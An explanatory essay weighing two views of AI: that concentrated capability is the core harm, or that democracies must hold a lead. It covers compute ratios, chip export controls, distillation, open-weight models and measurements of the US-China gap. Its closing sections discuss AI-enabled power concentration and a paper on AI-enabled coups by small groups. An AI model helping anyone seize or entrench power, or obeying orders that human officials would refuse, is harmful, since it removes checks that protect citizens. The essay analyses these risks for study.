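# Concentrated AI capability: the harm itself, or a lead that democracies must hold

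## What the two views hold

A few companies, nearly all of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. American companies also own most of the advanced chips that such models run on, and competing Chinese laboratories are some months behind. People on both sides of a growing political dispute accept this description but disagree about which part of it is dangerous.

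The *concentration view* holds that concentrating AI capability in a few hands is itself the central harm, no matter who holds it. The *lead view* holds that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI and manage the concentration that this involves. "AI capability" includes both what AI systems can do and the means to build them and run them in large numbers.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies need *compute*, or computing power, chiefly from advanced chips in data centers, both to train a model and to run it for users. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), the fullest recent statement of the lead view, treats compute as the ingredient without which the others are worth little. Part of the reasoning is that compute compounds, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find more ways to get more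 out of each chip.

In this debate, a *lead* can mean months of model progress, a ratio of compute, or how widely people use one country's AI, and its size can vary greatly depending on the measure. Anthropic puts American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would give the United States about eleven times China's compute. It also acknowledges that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to work faster in its economy and security services.

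A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how one is supposed to arise. At some point AI does most of the research that produces better AI (recursive self-improvement), so progress speeds up and the leader pulls further ahead. The leader then applies its systems to cyberattack, drones and missile defense until it can disable every rival, including nuclear powers, with little harm to itself. If both steps happen, a few months' lead at the right moment could be decisive; otherwise, a lead is an ordinary advantage, like having a better air force.

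### The lead view since 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the starkest case for the lead view in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. In his summary, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) reproduced, he warns that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the survival of "the free world" is at stake. Amadori and colleagues quote his estimate that a lead of "mere months" could be enough. They also quote the outcome he hopes for, in which the United States offers China a deal once China can see that it will lose. The United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise noninterference in return for limits on the spread of the technology.

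That July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a milder version in the *Washington Post*. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports his claim that there is "no third option" besides a future in which the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and one in which authoritarian governments use AI to cement and expand their power.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a reason for the urgency in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay is mostly hopeful about medicine and growth, but gloomier about politics. Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favor democracy by itself, and some reason to think the opposite, since it improves propaganda and surveillance. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, and suggests that a coalition of them might turn a temporary advantage into a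 lasting one, an "eternal 1991". *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats his definition of "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at once.

People outside the laboratories also hold the lead view. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States to work with allies to secure a "democratic advantage" at the frontier. Among the laboratories, Anthropic complained after the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that governments were giving too little attention to the need for democracies to keep the lead.

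The 2028 paper argues that the political systems in which people build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use everywhere. It argues that AI could free authoritarian rulers from the human enforcers they have always depended on, and that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is the only such ruler with well-funded laboratories near the frontier. Anthropic also makes a military argument, that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and chains software vulnerabilities on its own, the CCP could have used it first against American infrastructure. Anthropic adds that a close race would tempt companies in both countries to skip safety work.

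Anthropic therefore sets a target of an American lead of 12 to 24 months in model capability by 2028. To reach it, Anthropic proposes tightening export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to certain countries), acting against distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities), and promoting American AI abroad. It dislikes the word "race" because it expects a contest with no finish line.

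This claim is weaker than Aschenbrenner's. His argument depends on a lead of months being decisive, while Anthropic's depends on a year or two of "breathing room" providing something useful, such as time to write rules or bargaining power with Beijing. The stronger claim still recurs, though. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

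*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out something odd in the case against China. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the CCP, but repressing its own people does not by itself make a government a threat to other countries. This is a fair objection to the argument from repression alone. It does not answer Amodei's other argument, that a state with powerful AI could overpower states without it, because that argument is about what the technology would let any holder do, including a democracy. People who hold the concentration view start from roughly that point.

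### The concentration view

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, agrees that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that restricting access can seem a reasonable response. But he objects that the restrictions together create a world where "a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier". His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed course after researchers protested, but Konwinski still objects that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

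Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies and public funders would share frontier-scale compute and work in the open. He finds encouragement in the early internet, where particular engineers kept the basic protocols open although telephone and computing companies had good reason to close them. The precedent is awkward because anyone could implement a protocol cheaply, whereas a new frontier model, by Konwinski's own account, costs billions of dollars. He admits that the commons would not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that having fewer resources will push its researchers toward ideas those laboratories have missed.

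The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, goes much further. It calls the matter "a fight about power, not progress" and describes investment in AI as a way for a few to hoard power by controlling information and infrastructure and by supporting friendly politicians. It wants campaigners to take up immediate harms that require neither a superintelligence nor a rival state. These include the cuts that Elon Musk's DOGE team made to federal agencies in the name of efficiency, data centers that draw down aquifers and raise electricity costs, and software that uses personal data to set each customer's price or each worker's wage.

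At the other extreme, Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, focus only on the worst case. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. Their definition of extreme concentration has three conditions: AI must let one actor or a small group acquire great power, the group must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the new order must become so entrenched that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". The group could gain power gradually, quickly through recursive self-improvement, or suddenly by hacking or seizing the systems. AI differs most from older tools in how it could entrench power. Heads of state have always needed generals and officials, who might refuse or rebel, and ordinary people have had leverage because someone needed their labor, but AI could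 replace both the officials and the workers.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also supports the concentration view. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which he published in August 2026, he treats a balance of power as the foundation of safety. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity and business. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that he compares one holder with universal access and skips the likely case in between, where everybody has some access and a few have far more. Meta's plan looks like that case, since it offers free versions to billions of people and an auction for anyone willing to pay for more compute.

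### Countries, companies and people

Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify where capability is concentrated. One state or bloc can have far more than the rest, and so can one company. Capability can also be concentrated in one person within a state or company, when a president or chief executive can do by command what used to take thousands of willing staff.

In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, a small number of laboratories lead at the frontier, all of them in the United States. Anthropic counts this as a success for democracies, while Konwinski would see it as the outcome he warns against. The two views don't contradict each other, because Anthropic writes mostly about how capability divides between the United States and China, and Konwinski about how it divides between a few laboratories and everyone else.

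A change that disperses capability in one of these places can have no effect in another, or make things worse in the other side's view. The clearest case is Kimi K3, a Chinese model from the summer of 2026. Its developer released it as an open-weight model, meaning that its trained parameters are public and anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) called it a double shock because it also performed as well as the leading models. The release was good news for people worried about a few gatekeepers, but about the worst news of the year for people worried about the American lead. Export controls work the other way, widening the gap between countries without adding a competitor inside the United States.

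The two sides come closest to agreeing on the danger of a few people controlling AI capability. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says his main fear about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Stead and Hobbs describe the same mechanism, which they call unitary leadership. Amadori and colleagues observe that a state that wins an AI race may not remain internally stable. Neither side's preferred remedy obviously addresses this danger. A longer lead over China would not increase the number of people needed to operate a drone army, and ten competing laboratories could each answer to one person.

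### What "core harm" can mean

People who call concentration the core harm may mean that it is bad in itself, that it causes the other harms, or that it makes a catastrophe more likely. Different facts bear on each claim, and people often talk past each other because they answer one claim with evidence about another.

Konwinski objects to Anthropic's power as bad in itself. He thinks it was wrong that the company could make the decision at all, even though it backed down and the lasting damage was probably small. Philosophers who call subjection to such power "domination" make a similar argument. Evidence that the laboratories cannot decide as they please would count against this claim, but evidence that they behave well would not. For example, users might be able to move to an equally good model within days, or a regulator might routinely overrule the laboratories. One can also reject the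 claim on moral grounds, by holding that power harms no one unless it is misused.

The AI Now Institute claims that concentration causes the harm, and a causal claim is easier to test. If many small firms running open-weight models set individual wages and prices as aggressively as the giants do, concentration is not the root of that harm. The institute's own examples give some reason for doubt, because the firms it describes adjusting prices range from grocery stores to insurance brokers, and few of them build AI. The spread of capability plainly causes other harms, such as a lone attacker using a freely downloadable model to break into a hospital's computers. But a single company's control over infrastructure that everyone depends on is hard to explain by anything except concentration.

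Stead and Hobbs treat concentration as a risk factor. They write that power has to be exercised before it harms anyone, so the important questions are how likely its holders are to use it and whether anyone could undo the result. Their claim would be weaker if holders of large technological advantages had rarely managed to turn them into lasting control, or if AI rivals reliably caught up before a leader could entrench itself. They propose looking at historical cases, but the outcome they fear has never fully happened, so any case will match only in part.

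Someone who believes democracies must hold the lead in AI can easily accept that concentrated capability is a risk factor and weigh it against the risk of an authoritarian state being ahead. It is harder for them to accept that concentration is bad in itself, because the outcome they are working toward would then include a wrong that is, at best, worth tolerating.

### Mixed positions, and who benefits

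Few of these people hold either view in pure form. Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies" and cites the East India Company as a firm that took on state powers. His January 2026 essay ranks the actors he fears in order of severity: the CCP, democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies, which are his own industry. He wants democracies to use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He remains in the lead camp because of this ranking and his belief that only comparably powerful AI can counter powerful AI.

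Zuckerberg also combines the two views. He wants power spread among individuals, and Meta lists "ensuring the US and democratic countries lead" among its concerns. Konwinski gives national competitiveness as one of his reasons for an open frontier. Axios reports that Altman sells closed models, backs investment in open ones, and says his researchers helped shape a petition for tools to deliberately slow AI development.

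The disagreement is often about which danger to deal with first when the remedies conflict, as they do over distillation. Anthropic wants lawmakers to make clear that large-scale distillation by Chinese laboratories is illegal. Zuckerberg wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). A rule against copying protects both the country's lead and the leading companies' position, and no one has proposed a way to protect only the country's lead.

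Each position also serves the interests of the people who hold it. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and cheap copies and open-weight rivals take business from them. The Decoder reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with the data company Palantir. Anthropic later had a dispute with the Department of War, which Stead and Hobbs call a "warning shot". According to Ma, Altman's op-ed asked for many more data centers and power plants, which OpenAI needs. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence, according to his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

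The commercial opponents of concentration have as much at stake. Jensen Huang, who rallied other companies behind open models in July 2026, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who wants to run those models. Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it gains when their advantage spreads to other companies. It pays for its compute with advertising, which Zuckerberg's letter doesn't mention. Konwinski is recruiting for the commons he recommends. The AI Now Institute has no models to sell, but it is building a political movement against what it calls tech oligarchy and selects its cases for their use in campaigns.

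A company's interest predicts fairly well which danger its chief executive will put first, but it doesn't show who is right. Some of what these executives say also goes against their interest. Amodei, for example, asks for mandatory testing that would bind his own company. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, whom Chan and Ortutay interviewed, thinks Zuckerberg is right about the importance of open models, but also thinks that if everyone ends up using Meta's, only Meta will benefit.

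## How concentrated AI capability is, and what keeps it so

Training a frontier model takes more chips every year, which is the simplest reason why so few companies do it. OpenAI needed about 25,000 graphics processors, the kind of chip most AI runs on, to train GPT-4 in 2023. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives that figure and cites expert estimates that the number could reach millions by 2030. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a company that started level with the leaders but didn't increase its computation for two years would end up using about a twentieth of what they use.

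Money alone isn't enough to build AI capability, because the best chips come from a very narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them in California, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and both depend on ASML, in the Netherlands, for the lithography machines that print the circuits. China's best alternative is Huawei, but its manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it packs transistors less densely.

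In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's flagship chip is also only about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's, so its total output, measured in computing power, would be about 4% of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. David Feith, testifying to Congress in June 2026, cited a lower figure of 1% to 2%, partly because it compares Huawei with all American production, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

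Memory is a separate bottleneck for China, which makes little of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to keep their processors supplied with data. The longer Epoch AI study behind Somala and Bye's article puts Nvidia's supply of usable memory at 73 times Huawei's in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But over the same two years, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte rises from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Huawei's memory shortage would therefore ease considerably, but its weaker processors would still limit its computing power.

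### How a lead pays for itself

More chips also let a laboratory run more experiments at once, which speeds up its research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The two estimates are consistent with research speed growing as the square root of compute, so that doubling the speed takes about four times the chips.

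AI now does part of this research, so laboratories use chips to run AI researchers as well as experiments. Parrack's figure of 1.9 is based on the assumption that both laboratories have equally good models. If the American laboratory also uses better models for the research, its advantage is larger.

Revenue helps leading laboratories stay ahead because it pays for the chips that produce the next model, which brings in more customers. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), observes that American laboratories earn far more than Chinese ones and can therefore hire many of the world's best engineers, including Chinese researchers who come partly for the compute. Cheap rivals weaken this cycle by holding down prices. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the American standards agency NIST, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek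 V4 with the most cost-competitive American model it had chosen, DeepSeek's was cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53%.

These forces don't depend on government action, and they would concentrate capability in a few companies even if the United States and China were friends. Government policy mostly determines each country's share of that capability.

### Chip controls and the ways around them

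As Brookings' *Ball game's over* explains, the Biden administration's 2022 export controls cut China off from high-end AI chips, the equipment for making them, and the components for building that equipment. A ban on chips alone would have left China free to buy the equipment and make its own chips. In 2023, the administration closed technical gaps in the controls and acted against smuggling.

Washington later loosened its chip export controls by allowing Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip a generation behind its best. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. But according to the newsletter AI Central, the US commerce secretary confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, because Beijing preferred to steer buyers toward domestic suppliers.

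The size of the American lead in compute therefore depends heavily on decisions by the American and Chinese governments. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. If the US government approved exports of the B30A, a less powerful version of Nvidia's current-generation chips, the ratio would fall below four.

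There is fairly good evidence that the controls on chips have worked. Chinese executives name the shortage of compute as their main constraint, and Anthropic reports that one of them called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge". Critics reply that the controls have given Huawei a captive market. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and SMIC plans to double its production of the relevant type of chip, according to AI Central. Huawei can grow quickly and still lose ground if Nvidia grows faster, and an analysis that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It's also unclear whether selling China more chips would have slowed Huawei down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the H200 decision didn't appear to be altering China's drive to make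 its own chips.

Restricted chips have also reached China despite the controls. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now held by Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion. Any such total is partly guesswork because smuggled sales go unreported.

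Renting chips abroad was easier for Chinese companies than smuggling them, and until recently it was legal. Export law covered the sale of a chip but not its remote use, so a Chinese company could train a model on American chips in Malaysia without importing anything. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. The line between renting and smuggling can be hard to police. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia computing to Chinese customers. Investigators have looked into whether some of its chips reached China, which the company denies.

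In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would count remote access as an export, but the Senate didn't take it up before the Commerce Department acted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists three reasonable grounds for hesitating: renting chips to Chinese companies gives the American government a view of what they are doing, keeps customers with American cloud providers, and lets Washington threaten to cut off access.

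The Commerce Department settled the matter with its own rule, which took effect on November 19. The rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Officials previously only had to stop shipments, but now they have to monitor how companies use chips over years.

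The rule targets a large source of compute. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access to foreign chips at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. (The H100, from 2022, is the usual unit for comparing chips.) Somala and Bye estimate Huawei's entire 2026 output at about 750,000 H100-equivalents. If both estimates are roughly right, China will get more computing power this year by renting abroad than Huawei will manufacture.

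It is too early to know what the rule has achieved. The best hint comes from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 story in Singapore's *Business Times*. According to the story, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The story relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has an interest in how dependent Washington thinks it is, though it is unclear whether it would rather seem more or less dependent.

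### Copying, withholding and publishing models

A company with too few chips to develop an AI capability itself can still copy it from a company that has enough. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories distill American models on a large scale, opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers and training their own models on them. The laboratories get much of the original's skill without having to repeat the failed experiments that went into it.

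American officials have started to respond to distillation. The White House has issued a memo on it, and a bill against it passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously. The companies block the accounts they find doing it. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation helps, although Anthropic can point to a Chinese state-owned outlet that called it the "back door" on which China's laboratories depend. Distillation can't fully explain Chinese progress, because the copier still has to train a large model. Anthropic notes that effective distillation requires a minimum amount of compute, so chip controls limit copying too.

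A developer can prevent copying altogether by not selling the model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, in a program called Project Glasswing, so that defenders would have it before attackers did. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. A Chinese analyst compared his country to someone sharpening swords while the other side brought up a "fully automatic Gatling gun".

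The Firefox result is good evidence that a head start helps defenders on Anthropic's list, but it doesn't show how long the head start lasted or how software projects outside the program fared. Restricted release also concentrates capability differently from export controls. An elected government sets export rules, which restrict access by country, whereas Anthropic drew up its own list, and most of those left off it were Americans and allies.

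Open-weight models spread AI capability, since no one can recall a model once its parameters are public. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the largest so far, at 2.8 trillion parameters, but its size limits how far it spreads capability. At one byte per parameter, it fills 2.8 terabytes of memory, so running it takes a rack of expensive chips. Most users will rent access instead, often from a data center full of American hardware. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips also helps Chinese models reach customers around the world. Open release may not last, since Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

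Published research also spreads capability, though less visibly. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year. When a laboratory publishes the method behind such a gain, every other laboratory can get more out of its own chips. DeepSeek has published a technical paper on V4. The American companies have more to lose by publishing, but a secret method is only a few sentences long, and an employee who leaves can take it to a competitor. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model parameters or algorithmic secrets, and says that the leading laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a state.

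### Current measurements

Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese compute don't all measure the same thing. Parrack's estimate from October 2026 is 9:1, and Wang's from November is roughly 7:1. The ratio of about 11:1 that Anthropic cites assumes tighter restrictions. The Institute for Progress's estimate of 31:1 is also conditional and counts only new chips in a single year.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centers in China. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove. From this, they estimated that the servers could draw 286 megawatts across four buildings. They then used Huawei's chip sales, assuming installation takes four months, to estimate which chips were in the three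 buildings already running. They put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times the capacity of the Chinese site at Horinger. The estimate for Horinger has a wide range because no one outside Huawei has seen the racks, but even the upper end would give it only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

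China isn't short of buildings or electricity, so it would have somewhere to put more AI chips if Washington lifted its export controls or Huawei solved its manufacturing problems. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) mapped more than a thousand Chinese data centers and put their total capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. Both totals include data centers that do no AI work.

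The gap between the best American and Chinese models is harder to measure, and estimates in 2026 have ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, two of which used questions that could not have been in the model's training data, and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek put its own lag at three to six months.

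After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, concluded that China had caught up. However, scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) found that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself had published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but beat Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, on only 12.

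Some analysts give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A month later, Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may slip as much as nine months behind.

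These figures conflict less than they seem to. The percentage gap shrinks as tests become too easy, since two models that both score above 90% must be within 10 points of each other. The measured gap also narrows whenever a Chinese model comes out and widens whenever an American one does. Six to nine months seems the best current estimate of the gap between models on sale. That estimate leaves out American models in private use, as Mythos Preview was among Anthropic's partners, so the actual gap may be larger.

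Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. By that count, AI development is more concentrated in the United States. Compute, however, may be more concentrated in China. If the United States has nine times China's compute but a leading American lab has only 3.5 times that of its Chinese counterpart, the Chinese lab's share of its country's compute is about two and a half times the American lab's. One Chinese cloud company leases a fifth of the Chinese data center capacity that Everlyn and colleagues mapped.

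### Why nine times the compute buys only months

Simple arithmetic explains much of why a country with nine times the compute is only six to nine months ahead. Some commentators conclude from the small lead that compute matters less than people think, and others that China must be cheating on a vast scale.

MacAskill and Moorhouse combine growth in computation and efficiency into a single measure, *effective compute*. It grows more than tenfold a year in the main stage of training, and more than thirtyfold when improvements developers make afterward are included. The figure for those later improvements rests on an informal estimate by Anthropic. At tenfold growth, a rival with one ninth of the leader's effective compute is a little over 11 months behind. At thirtyfold growth, the lag is just under eight months. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between individual laboratories, it is between four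 and seven months.

The calculation uses growth rates from early 2025, which could have changed, and assumes that Chinese laboratories get as much out of each chip as American ones. Its result is still close to the observed lag. The model gap is therefore about what one should expect from the compute gap, and explaining it doesn't require assuming that the controls have failed.

The same arithmetic partly supports Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month lead. If China could neither import nor smuggle chips, and the overall ratio rose toward the 31 that the Institute for Progress calculated for new chips, China would lag by 12 to 18 months. A lead of 18 to 24 months would require a further change, such as an effective end to distillation.

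Measuring the lead in months also leaves out how many copies of a model each country can run at once, which depends on how many chips it has. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this argument. It predicted that China would match American models that year, but expected the United States to keep its real advantage, the capacity to use AI across a whole economy. Parrack estimates that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers.

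### A lead that compounds

A country can tolerate a constant lag of some months. The fear of a decisive advantage depends on the lead in capability growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse show that, depending on the shape of the growth curve, this can happen even when both countries follow the same path and the time lag doesn't increase.

Suppose capability follows 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the number of years from now, so capability grows without limit as *t* approaches *T*. Let *T* be 10 for the leader and 11 for the follower, so the follower is always exactly one year behind.

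| Years from now | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 11 |

The ratio takes nine years to rise from 1.1 to 2, then reaches 11 in less than 11 months. If both sides instead improved by a constant 10% a year, the ratio for a follower one year behind would stay at 1.1. On the 1/(*T* − *t*) curve, the growth rate rises with capability because better AI is better at improving AI. The leader improves at 10% a year at the start and at 100% a year after nine years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own example concerns the size of economies and uses a different formula, *e* raised to the power *t*². With a one-unit head start, the leader's economy is about 20 times the follower's at time 1 and about 150 times at time 2.

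No real quantity becomes infinite, so the growth in the example must slow at some point. Whether the lead becomes overwhelming depends on when that happens. The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If distillation and published research cut the lag from a year to six months, the ratio at 9.9 years would be 6 instead of 11.

So far, the evidence fits exponential growth better. Training computation and efficiency have grown quickly but at fairly steady rates, with no clear sign that those rates are rising. CFR's article on DeepSeek suggested that the gap might be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their next models. The estimates from November are a little higher than those from the spring, but a change from seven or eight months to between six and nine is within the noise of these measurements.

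Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, instead model competition between states on the assumption that AI growth follows an S-curve, fast at first and then flattening as a country runs short of electricity, water, chips and skilled staff. The leader hits these limits first, and the follower narrows the gap. They propose the curve as a hypothesis and didn't derive it from data, so it is no better established than explosive growth. Which is closer to the truth depends on whether AI researchers find improvements faster than the remaining ones get harder to find, and nobody has measured that over a long enough period to say.

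### Two readings of the same figures

People who hold the lead view see these measurements as evidence of a valuable but incomplete advantage. Those who hold the concentration view think they show more control than anyone should have, and regard the gaps in that control as some of the few limits on it.

| Measurement | As an asset to protect | As the hazard itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About nine times China's compute (Parrack) | Democracies can field more AI than any rival, and could even afford to slow down | One country's companies could put more AI to work than everyone else could answer |
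| Huawei's output at about 4% of Nvidia's (Somala and Bye) | Controls on machines and memory are holding back the one serious competitor | Most of the world depends on a supply chain that Washington can close |
| Six to nine months between the best models (Wang) | A thin margin that one theft could wipe out | The nearest outside competition, which tighter controls would push further away |
| Three American frontier companies (Gul) | Rivals that check one another under democratic law | Three sets of executives deciding who may work at the frontier |
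| Mythos Preview for selected partners (Anthropic) | Defenders repair their software before attackers can strike | A private company choosing who gets protection first |

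## How control of AI could become power over a country's own people

Stead and Hobbs point out that rulers have always depended on generals, officials and workers. Any of them can refuse an order, and a ruler who expects refusals usually gives milder orders. AI could remove that restraint by replacing them, which is the main reason people fear that AI capability could become power over a country's own citizens.

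Large undertakings have needed many people, and that has been a check on those who run them. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the examples of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million. Anyone who runs something that size has to convince most of the staff that the work is at least acceptable, but a small group with a large AI workforce could skip that step.

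Historical evidence partly supports this argument. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a military coup as a coordination game. Most officers want to avoid fighting other soldiers and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to make success look certain, often by seizing a broadcasting station. When Soviet hard-liners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's special forces held back from storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

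Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupying powers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, and they did much better where soldiers and police changed sides. Some of that correlation probably arises because soldiers also desert governments that already seem about to fall.

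Refusing an order often fails to stop it. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the Chinese government court-martialed him and sent in other units. In 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and the next official in line dismissed him the same evening. But their departures helped turn Congress and the public against Nixon, who resigned the following August. An obedient AI system in the attorney general's place would have dismissed the prosecutor without that scandal.

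### Sudden seizure by a small group

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in detail how a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over a country. It assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, able to outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking. The paper estimates that if such AI used computation as efficiently as the human brain does, one developer could run between one and ten billion copies by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person.

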